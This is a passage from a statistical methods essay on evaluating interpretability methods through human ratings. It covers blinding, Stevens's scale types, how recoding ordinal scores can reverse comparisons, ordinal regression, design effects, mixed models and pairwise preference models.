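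Neither study gave the raters any neurons or features from a random network. A "similar" result could therefore mean that the designs are equally good, or that the raters would have answered in much the same way whatever they saw. The JumpReLU study did include an untrained autoencoder in its automated scoring, where it did markedly worse than the trained ones. Having the raters judge 30 or 40 of its features as well would have taken little extra work.

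Researchers often use a smaller design when they only want to know roughly what share of an autoencoder's features make sense. Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and had two of the paper's authors judge 30 features from each. A sample of 30 is enough to tell an autoencoder whose features are mostly interpretable from one whose features mostly aren't, but it is too small to rank similar autoencoders, because a share near one half has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points in each direction.

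### Pictures instead of passages

The same kind of rating works for features of image models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also measured whether raters saw the same meaning. They took 100 random features of DINOv3, an image model, and compared three ways of generating pictures that activate them. MACO adjusts the pixels directly until the activation is high. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating pictures. Their own method, EnergyDPS, steers an image generator using the feature's activation, without a text prompt.

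Raters saw four pictures in a grid, without the name of the method. They wrote a short description of what the four had in common and gave a score from 1 to 4. Each score had a definition. A 1 meant that the rater could not really see a shared concept or that the images were too unclear, a 2 meant a weak or vague hint, a 3 meant a reasonably visible concept, and a 4 meant a very clear one. Four people and two AI models did the rating. The people's average scores were:

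| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Rater 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Rater 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Rater 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Reported human mean | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Mean of all four | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |

The reported means match the average of the first three raters and leave out the fourth. Including all four puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS ranks first either way, because every rater gave it the highest average. But the size of its lead depends heavily on the rater. Its lead over MACO was 0.13 points for the first rater and 2.55 for the third.

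The third rater gave MACO an average of 1.02. With 100 grids and whole-number scores, at least 98 grids must have received a 1, while the first rater gave the same grids an average of 2.77. The rubric may partly explain the gap, since it covers both the clarity of the concept and the clarity of the images. MACO's pictures often contain fine, noisy patterns that don't occur in photographs. One person could give such a picture a 1 because it looks bad, and another a 3 because the noise clearly forms the shape of eyes. The combined score also favours EnergyDPS, whose image generator was trained on photographs and makes more natural pictures.

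The written descriptions offer a second measure. If a feature's pictures have a clear meaning, different people should describe them in similar words. Zhou, Luo and colleagues used CLIP to turn each description into a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together, and calculated how widely the vectors for the same pictures were spread. Descriptions with higher scores counted for more. In the usual formula for a weighted variance, with eⱼ for the vector of rater j's description and wⱼ for that rater's score, this is

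spread = Σⱼ wⱼ ‖eⱼ − ē‖² / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where ē is the weighted average of the vectors. The weights keep a half-hearted guess with a score of 1 from counting as much as a confident description with a 4.

The spread of raters' descriptions was 0.2505 for EnergyDPS, 0.2643 for DiffExplainer and 0.2917 for MACO, so the descriptions were most alike for EnergyDPS. Measuring the spread is useful because a rater can be sure of a meaning that nobody else sees, which a score alone would not reveal. But the numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, which one could get by mixing up the descriptions of different features and calculating the spread again. All three methods would look excellent if unrelated descriptions had a spread of 0.9, but poor if they had a spread of 0.32. A low spread can also result from vague descriptions, such as raters writing "a colourful pattern" for every feature.

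### One judgement or a sum of several

Anthropic's rubric and the "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" scale of the later studies both measure how clear a feature's meaning is, but they give quite different results for some features. For example, if a feature responds only to Hebrew text, a rater who interpreted it as "text that isn't in English" could honestly answer "Yes", but would have to take off points for specificity on the rubric.

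Raters using the rubric must also consider which tokens a feature promotes. A feature can respond to one recognisable kind of text but promote unrelated tokens. Raters who answer a single question may or may not lower their rating for this mismatch, and the Gated SAE study directed its raters' attention mainly to the activating passages.

Adding up the points requires deciding how much each item counts, and the only justification for giving 5 points to the activating tokens and 3 to the promoted ones is that it seemed sensible. Different features can also reach the same total for different reasons. A feature with a confident interpretation (3), perfectly fitting activations (5), no sensible effect on the output (0) and a vague meaning (1) scores 9, and so can a feature that is middling on every item. A researcher who wants to use features to change a model's behaviour would much prefer the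 second, but can only tell them apart by looking at the separate items.

The items also all depend on the interpretation the rater formed at the start, so they aren't the independent checks that the items of a true Likert scale are meant to be. If the rater misses the right interpretation, his ratings for his own confidence, the fit of the tokens and the fit of the outputs will all be lower, and a single mistake will produce five low ratings.

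Time is probably the main reason the single question became more common than the rubric. The Anthropic researchers call their procedure labour-intensive, and it covered 162 features and neurons, while the Gated and JumpReLU studies covered 342 and 405 features. Rating more features with a cruder score may well be better for comparing two autoencoders, since features within one autoencoder vary so much. The rubric is more useful for finding out what is wrong with a feature. A compromise would be to ask all raters the single question and apply the rubric to a random tenth of the features.

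### What blinding removes

Researchers who know which features come from their own autoencoder may try a little harder to find a meaning in them, because they hope those features will look good. Blinding raters to the source of each feature prevents this, and is especially important when the raters are the paper's authors.

Blinding works only if raters can't tell which method produced a feature. MACO's noisy pictures are easy to recognise after a few grids, even without a label, so the third rater in that study may in effect have been scoring the method. Text features can also reveal their source. Neurons tend to respond to a wider mix of passages than SAE features do, so an experienced rater will often guess correctly which is which. The differences between two types of autoencoder are subtler, but baseline SAEs tend to have many weak activations that Gated SAEs cut off, and a rater might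 notice this if the viewer shows weak activations. Researchers could check whether the blinding worked by asking raters to guess the source of each feature after scoring it. If it did, the guesses should be no better than chance.

Blinding can also fail for only some of a study's comparisons. Because of a technical problem in the Gated SAE study, raters judged the Gemma attention features separately and so knew which site those features came from. They still didn't know which features were Gated, so the comparison between designs remained blind. However, a rater who expected attention features to be hard to interpret could have rated them all lower, which would bias the comparison between sites.

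Even with perfect blinding, a rater who believes that autoencoders find meaningful features may be too ready to answer "Yes" for every feature. This hardly affects the difference between two designs, because it raises the scores of both, but it does affect any claim about the overall level, such as that most features are interpretable.

Some expert ratings look generous but reflect the raters' skill at recognizing patterns that outsiders would miss. One of Anthropic's features responded to some base64 strings and not to others, with no obvious rule. The researchers noticed that it responded especially to a token that stands for six spaces in a row, and worked out from this that it detects base64 that encodes ordinary text. The feature has a clear meaning, but only to someone who knows how base64 works and has the patience to decode it, so an outsider would have answered "No". A panel of outsiders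 would remove the authors' enthusiasm from the ratings, but it would also miss features like this one.

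## What may be done with ordinal scores

Nearly every result so far has been a mean of ratings, although no study of neurons has shown that the answers are evenly spaced. Researchers in psychology and education have argued for decades about whether it is acceptable to average such answers. The usual significance tests still work fairly well on them. The harder problem is that changing the numbers assigned to the answers can change which method has the higher mean.

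### Stevens's scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone could measure human sensation. Seven years of debate ended in disagreement, mainly over what "measurement" means. Stevens (1946), a Harvard psychologist, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement. He counted any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement and sorted scales into four types by what their numerals can represent.

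| Scale | What one can establish | Example | Changes that leave the scale intact | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Football players' numbers | Any exchange of labels | Counts, mode |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Equal differences | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation |
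| Ratio | Equal ratios | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Coefficient of variation |

Each type also permits the statistics in the rows above it. (Stevens called interval scales "quantitative" in the ordinary sense of the word, which bears on the wider dispute over whether ratings are quantitative evidence at all.)

Stevens's rule is that a statistic suits a scale if conclusions drawn from it stay the same under every renumbering that preserves the scale's information, which for an ordinal scale is the order of the answers. Suppose three raters answer "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". With the usual codes of 2, 4 and 5, the median answer is "agree", and it stays "agree" under any other numbers in the same order. The mean is 3.67, a little below "agree". If "strongly agree" is coded as 9 instead, the order is unchanged but the mean rises to 5, which is above "agree". *Statistics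 and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the rule with lengths in inches and centimetres. Both units are legitimate, so a conclusion should not depend on which one the researcher picked.

Stevens was more lenient than his table suggests. He thought that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal and that averaging scores on them is strictly "illegal", but he granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He wrote that the mean is in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

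Researchers often interpolate to get a median such as 3.8, but Stevens objected that interpolation assumes the scale points are evenly spaced, which is in doubt. Without interpolation, the median of a five-point item is very coarse, so two methods with means of 3.7 and 4.1 could easily both have a median of 4.

### Means, tests and single items

In *Likert scales*, a commentary for medical educators, Jamieson (2004) takes the strict side. She recommends reporting the median or mode and the share of each answer, and using non-parametric tests such as the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the answers. Paraphrasing three other researchers, she writes that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". She also notes that answers often cluster at one end or form two separate clusters, so the mean can be a poor summary even if the steps between answers are equal.

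Jamieson also passes on a useful check, which is that anyone who treats a score of 3 as interval data should be able to answer the question "3 what?". The 2014 precision score passes because 85% means 51 of 60 images, but the crowd's average of 3.57 for CLIP-Dissect fails because it has no identifiable unit.

Carifio and Perla (2008) defend averaging in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*. They cite simulations of the F-test, a standard test for comparing several means, in which ordinal data did not bias the results and only extreme differences in variance between the groups caused problems. They also cite studies in which Likert scales, meaning sums of several items, behaved like interval data, and they recommend using at least eight related items. They argue that Jamieson's side wrongly assumes a scale can't have properties its items lack, and they point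 out that molecules have properties atoms don't.

A sum might plausibly be more evenly spaced than its items, but only if the items differ in how easy they are to agree with. Raters would agree with "this description has something to do with the images" for all but the worst descriptions, and with "this description leaves nothing out" only for the best. Each item separates descriptions in one part of the range, so the sum could rise fairly steadily across all of it. The sum of eight rewordings of the same statement would have the same uneven steps as each one alone.

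Carifio and Perla limit their conclusion to analyses of more than one item, and say that analysing a single item "should only occur very rarely". Most rating studies of neurons analyse a single item, so their conclusion doesn't cover those studies. Anthropic's 14-point rubric comes closer to a summed scale, but it has only five items.

Another defence applies even to single items. Geoff Norman argued in 2010 that parametric tests, such as the t-test, are robust enough for Likert data, and Fayers (2011) responded in *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions*. If two methods' answers come from the same distribution, a t-test at the 5% level should report a difference about one time in twenty. *Robustness of statistical methods* reports that the rate was between 2% and 5.5% in earlier simulations with discrete data. The test is robust mainly because it compares means, and the mean of several hundred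 answers between 1 and 5 has a nearly normal distribution even if the answers don't.

Fayers agrees with most of what Norman wrote, but points out that this robustness mainly concerns false alarms. A test that ignores the shape of the data may still miss many real differences. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* reports more encouraging results from simulations, in which parametric tests had clear advantages over non-parametric ones and lost only a little power compared with tests on continuous data.

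A researcher can usually use a t-test to judge whether two mean ratings differ by more than chance, even if the steps between ratings are unequal. Equal steps matter when the researcher goes on to conclude that one method's descriptions fit better. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) similarly separates Stevens's concerns about measurement from the assumptions of statistical tests, which rarely mention levels of measurement. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's four types to choose statistics at all. But even a reader who rejects the typology has to deal with cases like the following one.

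### A comparison that reverses

Suppose raters score many descriptions from two methods. Method A's descriptions tend to score either high or low, while method B's consistently score near the middle. The last column recodes the five answers from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5, which preserves their order.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Usual mean | Recoded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
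| Method B | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Method A's mean is 0.1 higher than B's with the usual codes but 0.7 lower with the new ones. The new codes put "neither" far above "disagree" and close to "agree", which may be accurate for raters who only choose "disagree" when a description is plainly wrong. A much smaller change would also reverse the order. If "neither" counts as 3.2 and the other usual codes stay the same, B's mean is 3.52.

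A significance test doesn't reveal the problem. With 1,000 independent answers for each method, a t-test on the usual codes would favour A with a p-value of about 0.045. (Answers about the same neuron are not independent, so a real study would need more of them.)

Some alternatives to the mean have the same weakness. A's median lies between 2 and 5 and is by convention the midpoint, 3.5, which is higher than B's median of 3. After the recoding, A's midpoint is still 3.5 but B's median is 4, so B leads. Comparing the shares of good answers depends on the cutoff for "good". A leads by 50% to 40% if only 4s and 5s count, but B leads by 100% to 50% if 3s count too.

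Recoding the scores in a way that keeps their order doesn't change the result of the Mann–Whitney test. The test measures how often a random answer for A is higher than a random answer for B. Here that is exactly half the time, because A's 5s are higher than all of B's answers and A's 2s are lower than all of them, so the test favors neither method. That is fair, but it leaves out a difference that users would care about. Someone who checks every description by hand might prefer A, because half of its descriptions are excellent, while someone who has to use them unchecked would probably prefer B.

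### When no recoding can change the order

Some comparisons are safe from recoding, and there is a simple way to find out which. Write s₁ to s₅ for the numbers assigned to the five answers. Every answer contributes at least s₁ to the mean. An answer above 1 also contributes the step from s₁ to s₂, an answer above 2 contributes the next step as well, and so on. This gives

mean = s₁ + Σₖ (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ) × P(rating > k), for k from 1 to 4,

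and the difference between two methods is

mean of A − mean of B = Σₖ (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ) × [P_A(rating > k) − P_B(rating > k)].

If A has at least as large a share of answers as B above every cut-off, and a larger share above at least one, then A has the higher mean under any order-preserving coding, because every step between adjacent codes is positive. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If B has the larger share above even one cut-off, a coding with a large enough step there gives B the higher mean.

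In the example, A's share of answers above 2 is 50 percentage points lower than B's, but its share above 3 is 10 points higher and its share above 4 is 50 points higher. With the usual codes, A's mean minus B's is −0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.1. The recoding doubles the step from 2 to 3 and halves the next two steps, so the difference becomes −1.0 + 0.05 + 0.25 = −0.7.

Checking for dominance takes only four percentages per method, but a reader can't work them out from a mean and a margin of error. This is the best reason for papers to publish the full distribution of answers. Describe-and-Dissect probably dominates CLIP-Dissect in ResNet-50, where the means are 4.15 and 3.67, because a lead that large usually comes with fewer low answers and more high ones. The three formulas that averaged 3.95, 3.91 and 3.93 are too close to justify a guess. Even when one method dominates in the sample, small differences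 at a cut-off may be due to chance.

Sullivan and Artino, who advise medical educators on the same question, also think a frequency distribution is usually more helpful than a mean. They add that reporting the mean of Likert answers to two decimal places is rarely enlightening.

The three-by-three table from the Gated SAE study is a good model for paired ratings, because its row and column totals give the distribution for each design. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test in that study is less safe than it looks. Although textbooks class it as non-parametric, it ranks the sizes of the differences, so the codes 0, 1 and 2 make the step from "No" to "Maybe" equal to the step from "Maybe" to "Yes". A sign test, which counts only which feature in each pair got the better answer, would avoid this but would usually have less power. (Stevens noticed a similar problem with rank-order correlation, which he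 said really requires an interval scale. Jamieson nevertheless lists it among the statistics suitable for ordinal data.)

### What an average of 0.655 means

The CLIP-Dissect study with two evaluators counted a "maybe" as half a "yes", and Oikarinen and Weng write that the average can be thought of as the percentage of neurons well described. Let y be the share of "yes" answers and m the share of "maybe" answers. Then

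average = y + m/2,

which equals the share of "yes" answers only if nobody ever says "maybe". If every answer in a layer is a "maybe", the average is 0.5, but the percentage of neurons well described is either zero or 100%, depending on whether a "maybe" counts.

The evaluators' disagreements narrow the range of 31% to 65.5% given earlier for the share of "yes" answers. They gave different answers for 31.6% of the 500 neurons, but one said "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4%. For the remaining 29.2%, exactly one of them said "maybe", so at least 14.6% of all answers were "maybe". Because each "maybe" counts as half a "yes" in the 65.5% figure, the share of "yes" answers can be at most 65.5% − 7.3%, or about 58%. A similar calculation raises the minimum to 32%. Both evaluators said "yes" for between 16% and 57% of the neurons. The claim that the descriptions were a good match for 65.5%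 of neurons therefore overstates the share if a good match means a "yes".

Oikarinen and Weng say that descriptions are good for 55% to 80% of neurons, depending on the layer. That range roughly matches the averages for ResNet-50, but the third block of ResNet-18 averaged only 0.41.

The average makes more sense as a rough measure of how many images fit. Under the evaluators' guidelines, "maybe" covers three to six fitting images out of ten, so "no" covers up to two and "yes" seven or more. The midpoints of these ranges are 1, 4.5 and 8.5 images, so the two steps are nearly equal and placing "maybe" halfway is reasonable. With these midpoints, an average of 0.655 corresponds to about 58% of the top images fitting their descriptions, whatever the mixture of answers. But a "maybe" can also mean that a description fits most of the images too loosely, which a count of images doesn't capture.

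### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression lets a researcher compare methods without assuming equal steps. It works as follows:

1. Each rater forms an impression of how well a description fits. The model treats the impression as a point on a continuous line that nobody observes directly. Its expected position is the latent value η, and individual impressions scatter randomly around it.
2. Four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, divide the line into five stretches, one for each answer. An impression between τ₃ and τ₄ produces a 4. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced.
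3. The probability of an answer no higher than k is the probability that the impression falls below the kth threshold, P(rating ≤ k) = F(τₖ − η). F is the cumulative distribution of the scatter. A normal distribution gives the ordered-probit model and a logistic one gives the ordered-logit model.
4. The latent value is a sum of effects, such as η = method + neuron + rater. The rater's effect allows for strictness, and the neuron's effect allows for some neurons being easier to describe.
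5. Software finds the thresholds and effects that best account for the observed answers. The difference between the method effects is the result, in units of the scatter's standard deviation for a probit model.

For example, if the scatter is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the thresholds are at −1.5, −0.5, 0 and 1, the interval for "neither" is half as wide as the interval for "disagree" or "agree".

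| Latent value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 24% | 19% | 34% | 16% | 3.28 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 14% | 15% | 38% | 31% | 3.82 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 24% | 69% | 4.60 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 14% | 84% | 4.81 |

An improvement of 0.5 on the latent line raises the mean rating by 0.54 near the middle of the scale and by 0.21 near the top, where many answers are already 5s. A method that improves on a good method will therefore show a smaller gain in mean rating than one that improves on a mediocre method by the same latent amount.

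An ordinal model doesn't assume equal steps between ratings, but it does make assumptions about how the underlying judgments scatter, such as that they follow a normal curve. If only one method is rated, four free thresholds can reproduce any distribution of ratings exactly, so the data can't show that the normal curve is wrong. The assumptions can be tested when several methods are rated and the model uses the same thresholds for all of them. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for fitting such models in R, so the extra work is now fairly small.

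### False alarms and inversions

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles mentioning "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats the codes as true quantities. According to the lecture slides *Ordinal Models*, there were 68 such articles. Liddell and Kruschke showed that metric models can indicate effects that don't exist, miss effects that do, and put two groups in the wrong order. Averaging several ordinal items didn't reduce these problems, which is what one would expect if the items share the same uneven steps. This result contradicts Carifio and Perla's case for summed scales.

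A blog post with the same title, *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), compares the ratings of two films. A metric model strongly favours one film and an ordered-probit model strongly favours the other. The ordered-probit model fits the ratings much better.

Inversions can happen when one group's impressions vary more than the other's. With the thresholds from the table, suppose method C has a mean latent value of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while method D has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. D has the higher latent mean, but its mean rating is 3.98 and C's is 4.48. D's failures lower its mean rating, and its best descriptions can't make up for them because ratings stop at 5.

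The same mechanism explains how simulations can show the t-test to be reliable while Liddell and Kruschke find false alarms. If D's average latent value were also 1.0, its mean rating would be 3.86, and a large study would almost certainly find a difference from C. By Norman's standard the test has worked, because the mean ratings do differ, but Liddell and Kruschke would call the result a false alarm, because the average latent values are equal.

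The latent average may not be the better guide. Raters would give D's descriptions a 1 or a 2 about 20% of the time and C's almost never, so many users would choose C. D's higher latent average also depends on how far its best descriptions lie beyond the top threshold. Raters can't report that distance, so it has to be estimated by assuming a normal curve. A method can even dominate another on the observed answers and still have the lower latent average. Researchers who allow the spread to differ between methods should report the spreads and the distributions of answers along with the latent averages.

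### More power from the same ratings

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, studied the statistical power of evaluations of computer-generated text, which is how often they would detect a real difference between two systems. Their setting resembles the neuron studies, with crowd workers or experts rating perhaps a hundred texts on a short ordinal scale.

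They fitted ordered-probit models to existing sets of ratings to get realistic thresholds and variation between raters and between texts. From these they simulated studies with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. The true difference between systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. They ran 100 simulated studies for each combination and analysed the data with both an ordinal model and a linear model that treated the ratings as interval data. Both models allowed for differences between raters and between texts.

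The ordinal model was more likely than the linear model to detect the difference in every setting, especially when the difference was small or the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear model had with 100. In the real data, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. Howcroft and Rieser conclude that, unless the ratings vary little, a study with 100 texts and three ratings per text would need the ordinal model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

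The simulations favour the ordinal model somewhat, because an ordered-probit model also generated the data. Its advantage could be smaller with real raters, who may shift their thresholds during a session or differ in how widely they space them. With a hundred simulated studies per setting, each estimate of power has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The ordinal model's advantage doesn't conflict with the finding that parametric tests outperform non-parametric ones, because ordinal regression is neither a t-test nor a rank test.

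For neuron studies, the gain would matter most in close comparisons, such as Describe-and-Dissect's scores of 3.97 with its final selection step and 3.84 without it. Anyone with the individual answers could reanalyse them without collecting new ratings. Howcroft and Rieser also recommend reducing noise before the analysis. In one of their datasets, researchers had collected new ratings of the same texts with more detailed instructions, and the raters agreed with one another more.

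## Comparing explanation methods by their ratings

Researchers who report a higher mean rating for their own method than for an older one usually conclude that their method is better. They mean this to hold for neurons and workers outside the study, so the gap between the two means has to be large compared with how much it would vary if someone repeated the study with different neurons and workers. Ratings of the same neuron tend to be similar, as do ratings by the same worker, and a margin of error that ignores this will be too small.

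### Three ratings of one neuron

Bai and colleagues report a mean of 4.15 ± 0.022 for Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50, but don't say what the ± stands for. Suppose it is a standard error, which measures how much the mean would typically vary between repetitions of the study. The means come from the 1,744 responses that passed the consistency check, so if those ratings were independent, their standard deviation would be 0.022 × √1744, or 0.92. Using all 2,400 ratings would give 1.08. The smaller count is also more plausible for MILAN, whose ± is 0.032. It gives a standard deviation of 1.34, while 2,400 ratings would give 1.57, which is more than the 1.41 expected from picking answers at random.

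The ± therefore looks like a standard error that treats each rating as a separate piece of evidence. (It could instead be a standard error over the averages for the 800 neurons, in which case it already allows for the following problem.)

Three workers rated each description. If "stripes" fits a neuron's images well, all three will probably give it a high score, so the second and third ratings add less information than ratings of two other neurons would. Let σ² be the variance of a single rating, m the number of ratings per description, and ρ the correlation between two ratings of the same description. The variance of their average is

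(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

instead of σ²/m. Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so 2,400 ratings are worth 1,200 independent ones. The standard error grows by √2, or 1.41, from 0.022 to 0.031.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but it shows which gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The table divides each gap by its standard error, and a ratio above about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level.

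| Comparison | Gap in mean rating | Gap ÷ standard error, independent ratings | Gap ÷ standard error, design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect over CLIP-Dissect, ResNet-50 | 0.48 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| MILAN over Network Dissection, ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Network Dissection over MILAN, ResNet-18 | 0.19 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Describe-and-Dissect's lead over CLIP-Dissect remains clear after the correction. The gap of 0.07 between MILAN and Network Dissection was too small to support a ranking even without the correction. The correction matters only in the last row, where the gap of 0.19 looks significant only if the ratings are independent. About 2.2 ratings per neuron remained after the consistency check, so the standard error should grow by a factor closer to 1.3 than 1.41. That would raise the ratio of the gap to its standard error from 1.7 to 1.8, which is still below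 2.

The design effect also helps in choosing between more raters per neuron and more neurons. With ρ = 0.5, ten raters for each of 800 neurons would produce 8,000 ratings, equivalent to about 1,450 independent ones. Going from three raters to ten would add 5,600 ratings but the equivalent of only about 250 independent ones. One rater for each of 2,400 neurons would give a more precise mean than either design, but nobody could then check whether raters agree.

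### Strict workers and shared screens

Ratings by the same worker also resemble each other, because some workers are strict and others say "agree" to nearly everything. Crowdsourcing workers often do many tasks from the same batch, so even a weak correlation can matter. If each worker gives 100 ratings and two ratings by the same worker correlate at 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, and the standard error is 2.4 times as large as it would be if the ratings were independent.

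Spreading the work over more people reduces this problem. In the human evaluations for *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, an average of 65 annotators shared 800 comparisons, about 12 each. With the same correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 1.6.

Differences in how strictly workers rate largely cancel out in Bai and colleagues' comparison, since every worker rated all four methods. But workers can also differ in which kinds of description they like. CLIP-Dissect usually gives a single word and Describe-and-Dissect a phrase, so a worker who likes fuller descriptions will favour Describe-and-Dissect on every screen, and subtracting one method's score from the other's doesn't remove that preference.

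Ratings from the same screen are paired, and the standard error of a gap depends on how the two methods' scores go together:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2c × SE(A) × SE(B),

where c is the correlation between the two means. The table above sets c to zero because papers rarely report it. If some neurons are easy for every method and others hard, c is positive and the gap is more certain than the separate margins suggest. If a good description makes the one next to it look worse, c could be negative and the gap less certain.

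Oikarinen and colleagues tested five methods on the same 100 neurons of ResNet-50, scoring each by the correlation between workers' selections of images and the neuron's activations. When the scores came from human answers alone, Linear Explanations, a method that can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, scored 0.178 ± 0.011 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.150 ± 0.013. These results are 1.7 standard errors apart if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated across neurons, and 2.3 if their correlation, c, is 0.5. Whether the results support a claim that Linear Explanations is better could therefore depend on c, which can be calculated only from the scores for each neuron.

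### Averages by neuron and mixed models

The simplest remedy is to make the neuron the unit of analysis:

1. For each rater of a neuron, subtract the score for method B from the score for method A.
2. Average these differences over the neuron's raters, which gives one number per neuron, dₖ.
3. Average the dₖ over all n neurons. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.
4. Apply a paired t-test or a signed-rank test to the dₖ.

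This accounts for both the pairing and the correlation within neurons without requiring estimates of ρ or c. Oikarinen and colleagues do part of this by using standard errors over neurons as their margins, but they give one for each method instead of one for each difference between methods.

In their study of Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues directly tested the differences between paired ratings. Pairs often tie when there are only three possible answers, so they used Pratt's version of the signed-rank test, which includes ties when ranking the differences instead of discarding them first. The 171 pairs weren't fully independent, because each Pythia rater contributed 15 of them, and a rater who happened to like something about Gated features would have influenced all 15.

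Averaging by neuron doesn't deal with workers who each rate many neurons. A mixed model can handle both groupings at once. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = method + neuron + rater + (neuron × method) + (rater × method) + noise

The method effects are fixed quantities that the researcher wants to know. The model treats the neuron and rater effects as random draws from larger populations and estimates how widely they vary. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) uses this structure for people's ratings of statements written by language models, with questions in place of neurons. Adapted to neurons, its formula in the notation of the statistical language R would be

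`rating ~ method + (1 + method | rater) + (1 + method | neuron)`

The two bracketed terms let raters and neurons differ both in their average ratings and in how those ratings vary by method. Leaving out the variation by method keeps the model simple but can bring back the original mistake. The general neuron effect only captures whether a neuron is easy to describe, which affects every method equally. The neuron × method effect captures whether CLIP-Dissect found a good word for a particular neuron. Without it, the model counts three ratings of one lucky description as three separate successes for the method.

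Mixed models can also fail to converge if there are too few raters to estimate how raters vary. It helps to check whether a simpler analysis gives the same result. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), which compares answers to questions about diabetes, used mixed models for its main analysis, then averaged the three raters' scores for each answer and compared matched pairs. *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries, fitted both a linear mixed model and an ordinal one, which allows for unequal steps between ratings.

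Researchers can use the same models to plan a study. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) takes the variation between workers and between items from existing datasets, then simulates studies with different numbers of each to see how often they would detect a real difference. For a paired comparison by neuron, a rough formula is enough. An 80% chance of detecting a gap requires about (2.8 × s / gap)² neurons, where s is the standard deviation of the dₖ. If s is 1, detecting the gap of 0.13 that Bai and colleagues found for their final selection step requires about 460 neurons, but they used 200.

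### Six comparisons from four methods

Comparing four methods in pairs takes six tests. If two methods are equally good, a test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%, and repeating them on a second network would raise it to 46%. These figures are approximate because some of the tests share methods and so aren't independent.

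The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with six tests each p-value must be below 0.0083. Holm's less strict version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. A researcher who only wants to know whether a new method beats each of three older ones needs to correct for three tests instead of six, if she chose those comparisons before seeing the results.

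Another approach is to first test whether the methods differ at all. For *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. A Friedman test, which compares rankings, gave a p-value of 0.0002. This is strong evidence that at least one method's ranks differ from the others', but it doesn't show which one. A claim that people prefer the new method therefore needs follow-up tests that compare the methods in pairs.

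### Choosing instead of scoring

*ShapBPT* used rankings because preferences are hard to measure on an absolute scale. When workers choose between explanations instead of scoring them, a worker's strictness doesn't matter, and nobody has to decide how far "agree" is from "strongly agree".

On ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues' workers chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as best 50.9% of the time and CLIP-Dissect's 23.1% of the time. These shares depend on which other methods are included in the comparison. If a fifth method merely reworded Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions, the two would split the same votes and get about 25% each. Describe-and-Dissect would then be only about two percentage points ahead of CLIP-Dissect, even though neither method's descriptions had changed.

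Comparing two methods at a time avoids vote-splitting. The usual way to combine the results is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method a strength θ and says that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(θ_A) / [exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)].

If people prefer A to B two thirds of the time, the odds are 2 to 1 and θ_A − θ_B is ln 2, or 0.69. If they also prefer B to C two thirds of the time, the model predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, so people should prefer A to C 80% of the time. Researchers can check this prediction, which might fail if people compare A with B on specificity but A with C on accuracy.

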